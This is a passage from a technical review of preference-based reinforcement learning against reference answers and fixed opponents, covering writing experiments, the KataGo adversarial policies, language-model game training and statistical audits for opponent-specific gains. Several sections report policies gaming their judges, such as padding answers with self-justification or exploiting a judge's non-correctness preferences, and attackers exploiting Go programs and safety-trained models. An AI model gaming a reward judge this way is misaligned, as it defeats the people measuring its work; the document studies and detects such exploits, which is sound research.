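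The worst result came from the strongest references. If a policy wins a share p of its comparisons on a prompt, and each reward is 0 or 1, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 when the policy wins half the time, but only 0.0475 when it wins 5% or 95% of the time. A policy that nearly always loses therefore learns as little from each comparison as one that nearly always wins. The losing policy also starts from a worse position, because the winning one has already improved. Lei and colleagues also attribute the poor result to the scarcity of wins early in training. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language agents that imitate stronger game players. Performance first rose and then fell as the players became stronger relative to the agent's base model.

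Training against the starting model may have worked so much better here than in the summarisation experiment partly because of the algorithm. Lei and colleagues used PPO, which trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward for each prompt and subtracts that prediction from the reward. Easy wins therefore produce little shared upward push. Munos and colleagues always subtracted one half, which left that push in. The handicap of coming second would also have delayed saturation. Neither study tested these explanations.

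### A reference that gets harder

A fixed reference is either too hard early in training or too easy later, so Lei and colleagues change the reference during training. Each prompt comes with five articles, one from the starting model and one each from Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, ranked from worst to best by a model's scores. The policy first competes with the worst article. If it wins, it competes with the next one when that prompt comes up again. If it ties or loses, the reference stays the same. The policy therefore reaches strong references sooner on easy prompts than on hard ones.

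A prompt moves up after a single win, even a lucky one, and never moves back down. But with about 400 training steps of 32 prompts each, drawn from 3,000 prompts, each prompt comes up only about four times, so most would never reach the fifth and best article. That may be an advantage, since training with the best articles alone went badly.

They compared this schedule with two simpler arrangements, this time averaging the scores from three writing benchmarks:

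| Schedule | Average score | Standard deviation over repeated evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 82.17 | 0.10 |
| All references mixed together | 83.41 | 0.23 |
| Easier half of the data first, then the harder half | 83.83 | 0.54 |
| References that rise with each win | 84.49 | 0.37 |

Training against rising references produced the largest gain, 2.32 points, compared with 1.24 for mixed references. Its lead over the two-stage schedule was only 0.66 points, about the same as the variation between evaluations, so confirming it would take several training runs of each kind. On WritingBench alone, the policy trained against rising references scored 87.23, which was 0.25 points higher than the policy trained against Qwen-Plus articles throughout, but that policy also trained on fewer prompts.

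These gains don't seem to depend on the judge used in training. When DeepSeek-V3 replaced Qwen-Plus as the judge, the average score was 84.30, almost the same as before.

### The best and worst of the SFT model's own answers

The ByteDance system described earlier, in which the policy competes with a "ground-truth" answer, provides another test of reference quality. The name is misleading because the answer came from the SFT model. To avoid paying people to write ideal answers, Xu and colleagues sampled n answers to each prompt from that model and had the policy compete against the one that a reward model scored highest.

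Changing n changes the strength of the opposing answer but not the model that wrote it. If the judge's rankings were perfectly consistent, a fresh answer from the SFT model would beat the best of n others with probability 1/(n + 1), since each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best. It would beat the worst of five with probability 5/6. The table compares these idealised starting win rates with the trained policy's overall score on an internal test of reasoning, maths, coding, knowledge, language and instruction following.

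| Reference answer | Idealised win rate at the start | Overall score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 5 | 83% | 40.1 |
| A single sample | 50% | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 17% | 40.7 |
| Best of 10 | 9% | 41.1 |
| Best of 15 | 6% | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 3% | 41.7 |
| Best of 40 | 2% | 41.3 |
| Best of 50 | 2% | 41.2 |

The policy improved steadily as the reference was strengthened from a single sample to the best of 30. The total improvement was 2.5 points, which is modest for such a large change in the opponent. Scores fell slightly when the reference was the best of more than 30 samples. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, whose top-ranked answer becomes less reliable as the number of candidates grows.

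Surprisingly, the worst of five samples made a better opponent than a single sample. If weakness alone made a reference harmful, the single sample should have been better. Xu and colleagues attribute the result to stability. A single sample may be excellent on one prompt and poor on the next, so the same reward means different things on different prompts, whereas the worst of five is more consistently poor. This explanation is plausible, and they also found that less stable references generally went with worse policies. But they report only one score for each reference, so the 0.9-point gap could also be chance.

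Very strong references helped here but hurt in the writing experiment. One possible reason is the form of the reward. Lei and colleagues gave every loss a reward of 0, however narrow it was. The ByteDance judge returns a probability, so an answer with a 10% chance of winning gets a higher reward than one with a 2% chance, and the policy can learn from losing answers. Another possible reason is that the SFT model can produce the best-of-30 answer, whereas the policy may be unable to match an article from a much larger model.

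Xu and colleagues also gave the value model the reference answer as input, so it could predict how hard that answer would be to beat. The policy then got credit for doing better than expected against that answer, not just for being compared with an easy one. Compared with a value model without the reference answer, this raised the reasoning score from 36.8 to 39.5 and the coding score from 15.8 to 18.9, but the instruction-following score fell from 38.4 to 38.0.

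In the largest test, on a model with 70 billion parameters, this method scored 52.3 overall on internal tests, compared with 50.9 for ordinary PPO. On public benchmarks, it scored 3.0 points higher on GPQA (science questions) and 2.4 higher on IFEval (instruction following), but 1.5 lower on LiveCodeBench (coding). The reward model and the opponent both changed, so the gain can't be credited to either one alone. The result does show that a policy can train against fixed answers from its own SFT model without falling behind conventional training on general tests, as the summarisation policy did.

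### Opponents drawn from the policy's own samples

Another way to keep the opponent from becoming too weak is to take it from the current policy. In *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, for example 16. The algorithm picks one at random as a temporary reference, and a judge compares the others with it. Answers that beat it get a reward of +1 and the rest get −1. If the reference is unusually good or bad, nearly all the rewards are the same. To filter out this saturation, the algorithm discards the prompt when 13 or more of the 16 rewards are the same.

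Jia and colleagues first considered keeping a good answer from an earlier round as the reference, but decided against it because the policy improves so much during training that an old answer soon becomes too easy to beat. They give no scores for that version, so this is their rationale rather than a measured result.

They did compare their method with conventional training on a reward model's scores, starting both times from Qwen3-32B-Base, which had not had any supervised fine-tuning. A separate scoring model, whose ratings agreed well with people's, rated the answers to 211 writing requests:

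| Training | Score on the writing requests | Average length of answer | Average length of self-justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.23 | – | – |
| Reward model's scores | 2.83 | 1,872 | 417 |
| Comparison with own samples | 3.84 | 1,292 | 58 |

The last column measures passages in which the model explains how well its answer meets the request. The reward model gave higher scores to answers with such passages. Some of the conventionally trained policy's answers had degenerated into gibberish, yet it scored 8.87 on WritingBench, while the policy that competed with its own samples scored 8.29. Jia and colleagues therefore treat the 8.87 as inflated. Their result is also a reason to be cautious about relying on WritingBench alone in the experiment on reference quality.

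Starting from an SFT model instead made the difference much smaller. On 166 prompts, human raters preferred the policy trained on its own samples to the SFT model 47 times and preferred the SFT model 13 times, with 106 ties. Against the conventionally trained policy, it won 28 times and lost 18, with 120 ties, or 53% if ties count as half a win. In both comparisons with conventional training, the judge differed as well as the opponent. The new judge writes a critique of the two answers before scoring them, and this alone might have discouraged the padding.

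In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model (the policy) on maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In a preliminary experiment, the policy learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge chose between two of the policy's solutions than when it assessed each solution alone. The judge chose partly on grounds other than correctness, and the policy learned those preferences more efficiently from the comparisons.

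## Experiments with fixed opponents in games and adversarial training

In a game, a player can't win by exploiting a judge, because the rules decide who wins. If a player beats one opponent almost every time but loses to weaker ones, it has learned more about that opponent than about the game. The clearest example comes from Go, and it is far more extreme than any result from the experiments with language models.

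### The KataGo adversary

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues tried to beat it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). It learned by playing against itself, and it normally searches through possible continuations before each move. Without search, it plays at about the level of a weak professional. The researchers froze one KataGo network, switched off its search and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it.

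The adversary started from random play and would have lost almost every game against the final network, so the researchers first trained it against an older, weaker network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. They moved on to a later network whenever the adversary won more than half its games. When choosing a move, the adversary could run its opponent's network to predict the reply. Training took about 92,000 games and 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

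The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the final network. Its win rate against the older network had been above 90% earlier in training but fell to about 22%.

By the odds rule, a player that beats the final network with odds of 1,047 to 1 should beat the weaker, older one at least 99.9% of the time. The 22% comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be from about 12% to 36%, but even 36% would be more than 60 percentage points short. The older network was also easy to beat by trickery, since without search it lost every game to a simple program that placed its stones at random.

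The adversary exploits the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass in turn. It secures one corner and leaves scattered stones in the large area that KataGo controls. KataGo passes, and the adversary ends the game by passing too. Under the computer rules that KataGo trained with, an empty area scores nothing for a player if it also touches the opponent's stones, so the adversary's corner is enough to win. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and won the three games in which it didn't pass. KataGo's network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average.

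Human players usually agree to remove hopeless stones before counting, and KataGo would have won under that convention. The trick therefore depends partly on the scoring rules, just as a trick that exploits a judge depends on that judge. It also works only against an opponent that passes too early. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, the adversary lost all 1,600 test games. One of the researchers, a Go novice, also beat the adversary easily.

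### New tricks and shared weaknesses

Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched network, and it found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 95.7% of its games even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. On a public Go server, the adversary played over 2,300 games and ranked at about novice level.

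The patch had also created a weakness. In some positions both players should pass, but the patched network usually could not. Another adversary learned to set up these positions. It consistently beat the patched network but lost to the unpatched one, so its gain depended on a fault that only the patched network had.

The ring attack was less specific to its opponent. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that even the best human players almost never beat. An expert on the team learned the attack from game records and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. An exploit can therefore work against other opponents that share the fault. Language models that learned from similar example answers may also share faults, so beating several of them would be weak evidence of a general improvement.

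Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against the ring attack. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the attack to the program's training. Tseng and colleagues also alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds, and built a Go program on a different type of neural network, a vision transformer. They then trained new adversaries against each:

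| Defence | Wins by earlier adversaries | Wins by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Attack positions added to training | 0% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few per cent | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% |

In the last column, the defender examined 65,536 positions per move. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, with differences a human player would easily handle.

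The first two defences produced gains that were mostly specific to the opponents used in training. Training against known attacks made those attacks nearly useless, but the networks improved much less against new ones. They did improve somewhat, since attackers generally needed more computing power to beat the defended networks when those networks searched deeply.

These results also suggest that self-play does not fully prevent overfitting to an opponent. KataGo learned almost entirely by self-play and still had faults that a novice would avoid. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because an opponent that reasons the same way as the player may never expose those faults.

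### What a rising win rate shows

Training against a fixed opponent can also give poor results without producing an exploit. The policy may improve in general and then plateau because it can learn little more from that opponent. It may also learn so inefficiently that it ends up weaker than other policies even against its own training opponent, as in the summarisation experiment. An exploiting policy like the KataGo adversary, by contrast, beats its training opponent very often and does much worse than expected against others. The game experiments with language models mostly look like plateaus or poor learning.

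Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game. They compared self-play with training against a fixed model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite:

| Training step | Gemini-trained policy's win rate over Gemini | Self-play policy's win rate over its version from 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
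| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

The researchers interpret the rise to 62.5% against Flash-Lite as exploitation. But any player that improves will win more often against an opponent that doesn't, while a self-play win rate stays near 50% because the opponent improves too. After self-play on all three games, a policy won an average of 47% of those games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model it had not trained against, compared with 18% for the untrained model. The policy had improved a lot even though its self-play win rate stayed near 50%, and the rise against Flash-Lite could reflect a similar improvement. To find out, the researchers would need the Gemini-trained policy's results against other opponents, before and after training.

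Self-play on the three games raised a small Qwen model's average on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 34.0 to 44.5. Training against Gemini improved reasoning less and then levelled off, and training against an opponent that moved at random led to a collapse. This favours self-play, but a policy could improve against every poker player without improving at algebra. Self-play also let the policy learn from the moves on both sides of each game. The results look more like a plateau than exploitation of the opponent, although a policy that still loses three games in eight has more to learn from its opponent.

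Results against several opponents are more informative, but they also need a baseline. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) describes a language model trained with reinforcement learning to play a game between a hider and a seeker. As seeker, it earned 38.3 points against a simple opponent, 1.0 against one that models how other players learn, and −8.6 against OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Its scores as hider followed the same pattern. Every player does worse as its opponents improve, so even a drop this steep might not indicate a narrow strategy. Using the odds rule to work out how much of the drop is surprising requires knowing how strong these opponents are against one another.

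### Weak, strong and equal opponents

*Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* compares a wider range of opponents. The researchers had Qwen2-7B, a small open model, play six games against a player that chose moves at random, against itself and against search programs of increasing strength. Before training, it won 57% of the time against the random player, about 50% against itself and between 5% and 35% against the search programs. They then trained it on the moves from each set of games and tested it against a random player, a strong search program, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

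Self-play gave the best average result, 50.1%, up from 32.2% before training. Lopsided games produced less varied moves because the stronger side kept winning in the same ways. Repeating moves from games against the weakest search program to match the amount of self-play data made the results worse.

The researchers' method of rating moves probably also favoured evenly matched games. They counted a move as good if the player won more than half the games in which it appeared. Many mediocre moves meet that standard against a weak opponent, and even good moves fall short of it against a strong one. Adjusting the threshold for the opponent's strength might have reduced the advantage of self-play.

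This looks like poor learning. An exploit is unlikely because the untrained model played all the games before the main comparison's training began, so the policy could not find a weakness, try it again and refine the exploit. The average over four test opponents could still hide some specialisation, for example if training against the random player helped mainly against random play.

*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* offers a more direct test, because it includes results against the training opponent itself. Big 2 is a card game for four players, each trying to get rid of their cards first, so an average player wins 25% of the time. The policies were small neural networks, not language models. One trained against copies of itself and another against three copies of a fixed scripted player called Smart. Each then played 1,000 games against three copies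 of each test opponent:

| Test opponents | Self-play policy | Smart-trained policy | Ratio of their odds of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart | 43.5% | 37.8% | 1.27 |
| Greedy, a simpler scripted player | 64.8% | 55.4% | 1.48 |
| Random | 90.1% | 83.9% | 1.75 |

The Smart-trained policy did worse than the self-play policy even against Smart, so it was not close to a best response. According to the study, games against a predictable opponent keep reaching the same situations, so the policy sees too little of the rest. The Smart-trained policy may also have done worse because it had less data. Both policies trained for the same number of games, but the self-play policy learned from all four seats and the Smart-trained policy from only one, which gave it roughly a quarter as many decisions to learn from.

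The last column may show some specialisation, since the Smart-trained policy trailed by the least against the opponent it had trained against. A second training algorithm gave ratios in the same order, but they were nearly equal (1.13, 1.15 and 1.17). With one training run of each kind, chance could explain the pattern. Any opponent-specific gain was too small to make up for the weaker learning.

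### Opponents that set the questions

In some training methods, the opponent sets a task and the policy tries to solve it. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model in two roles. A proposer starts from a known answer and writes a question that requires several web-style searches, and a solver tries to find the answer. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails. Both roles learn in the full method, but in a comparison run the proposer stayed fixed while the solver learned.

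The solver's reward soon levelled off near 0.9 against the fixed proposer. Its accuracy on two sets of unfamiliar questions rose at first and then fell. When the proposer was also trained, the solver's reward later dipped because the questions had become harder, but its accuracy on the unfamiliar questions did not fall.

A plateau alone would not explain why the solver got worse after it stopped improving. The decline suggests that the solver was adapting to peculiarities of the fixed proposer's questions, which is closer to an opponent-specific gain. The solver trained against the fixed proposer still averaged 44.2 over seven tests, compared with 41.5 before training and 49.5 for full self-play. More than half of its improvement came from one test, PopQA, where it gained 10.2 points. On two others it scored below the untrained model, by amounts small enough to be chance.

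Safety training has produced a similar result. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to respond safely to a fixed collection of harmful and harmless prompts. It soon did almost perfectly in training, but it was less safe on unfamiliar tests than a model trained against an attacker that kept adapting. Much of what it learned did transfer, since it was still safer than the untrained model. They also trained an attacker against a fixed defender. The attacker kept succeeding, but most of its attempts came to use a single approach, while the attempts of an attacker trained against an improving defender stayed more varied.

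### What carries over to judged text

The KataGo adversary wins by drawing KataGo into mistakes, such as passing too early or building a ring that it can't defend. A policy in ordinary preference training can take advantage of the reference's poor answers but can't cause them, because the reference answers the same prompt without seeing the policy's answer, often before training begins.

In Go, an opponent-specific gain can come entirely from how the players interact, even though the rules are consistent. When the models write their answers separately, such a gain requires judgements that depend on the opponent or a limit on the policy. Using games removes judge exploits from the results, but it also removes the judge's inconsistencies, which are a main source of opponent-specific gains in text. The Go results are therefore strong evidence that training can find a narrow winning strategy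 when one exists, but they don't show how often such strategies exist for written answers. Debates and negotiations between language models are closer to Go because each side responds to the other.

The adversary also had more freedom than a language model usually does. It started from random play, was trained without a KL penalty, and could query its opponent's network while planning. A KL penalty would have made such an unusual strategy hard to learn.

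Plateaus carry over more directly to language models, because saturation doesn't depend on whether the opponent reacts. The explanation for poor learning in Big 2, that a predictable opponent limits the situations the policy meets, applies less well because the reference model has no effect on which prompts the policy has to answer.

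## Tests that separate an exploit from a general improvement

A policy that exploits its reference may still improve against stronger opponents, but by less than it should, so it will rarely be as easy to catch as the KataGo adversary. Developers can look for this shortfall by testing the policy against several opponents. They can trace its source by splitting the win rate by type of answer, repairing the reference, and changing the judge. Each of these tests can mislead on its own.

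### Several opponents, before and after training

The basic test measures how well the policy does, before and after training, against the reference, an unrelated model of similar strength, and one or two stronger models. The unrelated model should come from a different developer, which makes it less likely to share the reference's faults. The policy usually starts as a copy of the reference, so the reference's results serve as the "before" figures. The odds rule then gives the expected gain against each of the other opponents, and a gain far below that suggests an exploit.

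A much stronger opponent may look like the toughest test, but it can hide real gains. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly and the trained policy beats the reference 80% of the time. The last two columns show what happens if the judge also picks the wrong answer at random in 5% of comparisons (all figures are invented):

| Opponent | True win rate before | True win rate after | True gain | Forecast from measured win rates | Measured win rate after |
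|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar strength | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| Stronger | 10% | 30.8% | 20.8 points | 35.3% | 32.7% |
| Far stronger | 1% | 3.9% | 2.9 points | 17.3% | 8.5% |

A 30-point improvement shrinks to three points against the far stronger model, and a small test could easily miss a difference that size. Most of the reference's recorded wins over that model are also judging errors. Training doesn't make these errors more common, but the odds rule multiplies them as if they were real wins, so the forecast is too high. The policy scores nearly nine points below its forecast and looks like an exploiter, although its improvement is completely general.

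*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of opponent affects model rankings. The study used each of 22 models in turn as the fixed opponent on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, a public benchmark, and compared each resulting ranking with one based on every possible pairing. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rank correlation was 0.957 for a mid-ranked opponent, Gemma 3 27B, but 0.818 for the strongest model, OpenAI's o3, and 0.827 for Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest. On about 500 of the prompts o3 beat every other model, so comparisons with o3 on those prompts could not show which of the others was better.

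When developers compare a policy before and after training, a prompt is informative only if the two versions get different verdicts. In the study, two models got different verdicts on 45% of prompts when the opponent was o3 and on 61% when it was the weaker o3 Mini. The share would probably be lower for two versions of one policy, which are more alike. Detecting that one model does better on 55% of the informative prompts takes 617 of them. At the study's rates, that means 1,012 prompts in total against o3 Mini and 1,372 against o3.

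The reference has the opposite problem, since by the end of training it may lose almost every comparison. It is still the right opponent for testing whether the policy beats the reference, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against using that result to draw conclusions about other pairs. To compare two versions of the policy, it is best to use an opponent that wins a fair share of comparisons against both. A small pilot can find one. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used only ten prompts and at least three models, their estimates of how informative each opponent was correlated with those from the full benchmark at above 0.86.

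Similar models often tie, so how a test counts ties also matters. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), giving two models the same random seed made ties more common and changed their win rates. In one constructed example with three models, the model that ranks last with separate seeds ranks first with shared seeds when only outright wins count. If each tie counts as half a win, the ranking is the same with separate or shared seeds.

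### How far ordinary models depart from the odds rule

Even models that were never trained against each other don't follow the odds rule exactly. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), by Xu, Ruis and colleagues, used each of 20 models in turn as the opponent on AlpacaEval. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. The rule therefore predicts that GPT-4 Turbo will beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. The actual figure was 72%, so a four-point departure can evidently occur without an exploit.

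Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings, but two nearly equal models can swap places over a tiny difference, and Xu and colleagues found no cycles between whole models. Cycles and other inconsistencies appeared on individual prompts. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, they affected 4.0% of prompts when the three models being compared differed widely in strength and 8.5% when they were similar. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, the share was above 20% in every case. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports that later studies also find such inconsistency common, and worse with weaker judges.

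An opponent of similar strength is therefore the most informative, but verdicts on such close pairs are also the least consistent. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that this inconsistency does little harm to a ranking. That is less reassuring for an audit, which also depends on the size of each win rate. With GPT-4 Turbo, judging every pair in both orders reduced inconsistency by 17% to 44% compared with choosing the order at random.

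Developers can also measure ordinary departures directly by running the same calculation on control models that never trained against the reference, such as the reward-trained policy in the summarisation experiment.

### Splitting the win rate by type of answer

Grouping prompts by how the reference answered them, for example with a refusal, a single line or a full answer, shows where the policy's wins come from. It doesn't show whether the gain transfers to other opponents, since a policy that stops refusing may improve against all of them. But it makes the odds rule much more reliable, because applied to overall win rates, the rule can show a shortfall where none exists.

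In the refusal example, this produced a forecast of 22.0% against the strong model, where the true figure is 20%. A small part of that gap comes from rounding, because the example had refusals beating the strong model 2% of the time, whereas fixed scores would give 1.3%. With 1.3%, every preference fits the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and most of the gap remains:

| Prompts | Share | Policy beats reference | Reference beats strong model | Forecast for policy against strong model | Actual |
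|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference refuses | 20% | 95% | 1.3% | 20% | 20% |
| Reference answers | 80% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| All, rule applied to overall win rates | 100% | 59% | 16.3% | 21.8% | 20% |

Within each type of prompt the forecast is exact. The error appears only when the win rates are averaged before the rule is applied.

Medical statisticians call this problem non-collapsibility. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki, 2019) gives an example in which a drug triples the odds of an outcome for both men and women. The outcome rises from 50% to 75% among men, who make up a quarter of the population, and from 25% to 50% among women. Over the whole population it rises from 31.25% to 56.25%, which multiplies the odds by only 2.83. Sampling error is not the cause, as *Making apples from oranges* explains,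 so a larger trial wouldn't remove the discrepancy.

The error can be much larger than two points. Suppose a policy beats its reference 75% of the time on every prompt, and the reference beats a stronger model 50% of the time on easy prompts and 5% on hard ones. If easy and hard prompts are equally common, the rule applied to the averages predicts that the policy will beat the stronger model 53.2% of the time. The true figure is 44.3%, so a general improvement falls nine points short of the prediction.

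Averaging can also hide an exploit. Suppose the policy instead beats the reference 95% of the time on half the prompts and 50% on the rest, and the reference beats the stronger model 20% of the time on all of them. The rule predicts that the policy will beat the stronger model 39.7% of the time, but the true figure is 51.3%. An exploit that lowered this win rate by 11 points would therefore not show up in the overall figures.

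Forecasts made by splitting the prompts are sensitive to small measurement errors when a win rate is close to zero. If developers measured the refusals' win rate against the strong model as 2% instead of 1.3%, the forecast for the refused prompts would rise from 20% to 28%. Finer groups also contain fewer prompts and so have larger margins of error.

### Repairing the reference

Developers can measure how much a particular fault contributes to the gain by removing it from the reference's answers and repeating the comparison. They can replace needless refusals with answers, expand one-line answers or rewrite a peculiar style in plain prose. The best way to replace a refusal is to resample the SFT model until it answers, because using a stronger model's answers would change the reference's ability as well as how often it refuses.

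Repairing the reference model's answers should lower the policy's win rate even if the policy's improvement is general. In the refusal example, repairing the refusals lowers it from 59% to 50%, although nothing about the policy was specific to that opponent. Developers can measure how much better the repaired answers are by comparing them directly with the originals, then use the odds rule to forecast the policy's new win rate. Only a drop below that forecast suggests an exploit.

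Rewriting can also change more than intended. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* with film reviews scored by a reward model. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review to switch whether it began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, so comparing originals with rewrites made an opening vowel seem to lower the score. When they switched the openings back with a second rewrite and compared the two rewrites, the apparent effect almost vanished, because the typos were gone from both.

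Developers can use the same method for length by expanding a one-line answer, cutting the result back to one line, and comparing the policy with both versions. Reber and colleagues proved that the method is unbiased if the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and simply add to the score. Both assumptions are doubtful for length, because expanding an answer usually adds facts and shortening it removes them, so the comparison measures length and information together.

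### Changing the judge

A policy can pass all the tests above by exploiting the judge, so developers should also have a different judge score the same answers. If the gain shrinks against all opponents under the second judge, the policy may have exploited the first. If the policy falls short against some opponents but not others under both judges, the gain is more likely to be opponent-specific.

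However, the new judge may be the inaccurate one. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), Han and Kim had five language models re-judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine systems. The correlation between each judge's ranking and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 (GPT-6 Luna) to 0.89 (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). Larger models did not agree more closely with voters, since Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 both scored 0.67. Three of the five judges also favoured systems from their own developer more than voters did, which is a reason to avoid a judge related to the policy. In the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, changing the opponent affected agreement with human rankings at least as much as changing the judge did.

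Agreement between two judges is also weaker evidence than it seems. Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22 of the 23 pairs of systems for which the human result was clear, and both got the same pair wrong, so the second judge added nothing. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different developers that were each right more than 90% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is roughly

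n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. Three judges with ρ = 0.56 are worth about 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was worth 2.2. Developers should therefore treat each prompt, not each vote, as one observation. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues ran, counting votes separately made a difference look significant when a test by prompt did not.

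An exploit learned against one judge can also work on others. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained a policy whose exploits also earned high scores from other judges and on a public benchmark. People should therefore judge at least a sample of the answers, checking the facts as well as saying which answer they prefer.

### A worked audit

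The following audit uses invented numbers throughout. A reference refuses 20% of prompts, answers 30% in a single line and answers the rest fully. After training, the developers compare the policy with three opponents on 2,000 new prompts. They judge each pair in both orders and count ties as half a win. The forecasts apply the odds rule within each type of prompt, and the margins are 95% confidence intervals:

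| Opponent | Before | After | Gain | Forecast | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 70% | 20.0 ± 2.0 points | n/a | n/a |
| Unrelated model of similar strength | 47.5% | 62.5% | 15.0 ± 2.6 points | 67.7% | 5.2 ± 3.9 points |
| Stronger model | 28.5% | 41.5% | 13.0 ± 2.5 points | 46.5% | 5.0 ± 4.4 points |

The policy has clearly improved against all three models, but it falls about five points short of both forecasts. Applying the rule to the overall win rates would have predicted 48.2% against the stronger model, adding 1.7 points to the shortfall. As a control, the developers run the same calculation on two policies that started from the same SFT model but trained without the reference as their opponent. One beats its forecast by 1 point and the other falls short by 2, so a five-point shortfall is larger than usual, but not by much.

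Splitting the results against the stronger model shows where the shortfall arises:

| Reference's answer | Prompts | Policy beats reference | Reference beats stronger model | Forecast for policy | Actual | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 400 | 90% | 5% | 32.1% | 32% | 0.1 ± 13.0 points |
| One line | 600 | 80% | 25% | 57.1% | 42% | 15.1 ± 7.8 points |
| Full answer | 1,000 | 56% | 40% | 45.9% | 45% | 0.9 ± 5.4 points |

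Almost all of the opponent-specific gain comes from the one-line answers. The policy's gain on refused prompts seems to transfer, but with a margin of 13 points, it could also include a sizeable exploit.

The margins follow from the standard errors of three win rates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a win rate p over n prompts without ties as √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval as 1.96 times that on either side. If p is the policy's win rate over the reference, r the reference's win rate over the stronger model and q the forecast, the forecast's standard error is approximately

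q(1 − q) · √(1 / (n · p(1 − p)) + 1 / (n · r(1 − r)))

For the one-line answers this comes to 3.4 points. The actual win rate has a standard error of 2.0 points, and the square root of the sum of their squares is 4.0, which gives a margin of 7.8. This treats the three win rates as independent, but they share the same prompts. A better method is to repeatedly resample whole prompts from the results, with replacement, and recalculate the shortfall each time.

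To find the sample size needed to detect a five-point change in win rate, the developers can use Miller's formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · v / 0.05²

The two constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, and v is the variance of the quantity measured on each prompt. Against the stronger model, v is 0.447 if the developers test the two versions of the policy on different prompts, and they need 1,400 prompts for each version. If they test both versions on the same prompts and the results have a correlation of 0.3, v falls to 0.313 and about 980 prompts are enough.

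Detecting a five-point shortfall takes more prompts, because the forecast also has errors. With 2,000 prompts, the overall shortfall has a standard error of 2.25 points. An 80% chance of detection requires a standard error of 5 / 2.8, or 1.79 points, which takes about 3,200 prompts, so this audit was lucky to find a significant result overall. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If that were true here, neither overall shortfall would be significant, though the shortfall for one-line answers might still be.

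Next, the developers expand the 600 one-line answers into paragraphs and then cut the paragraphs back to one line. The policy beats the shortened versions 80% of the time, the same rate as against the originals, so rewriting alone made little difference. The paragraphs beat the originals two-thirds of the time. From these two rates, the odds rule predicts that the policy will beat the paragraphs 66.7% of the time, but the policy wins only 52%. The shortfall of 14.7 ± 7.1 points is close to the one against the stronger model, which suggests that much of the policy's advantage depended on facing a very short answer.

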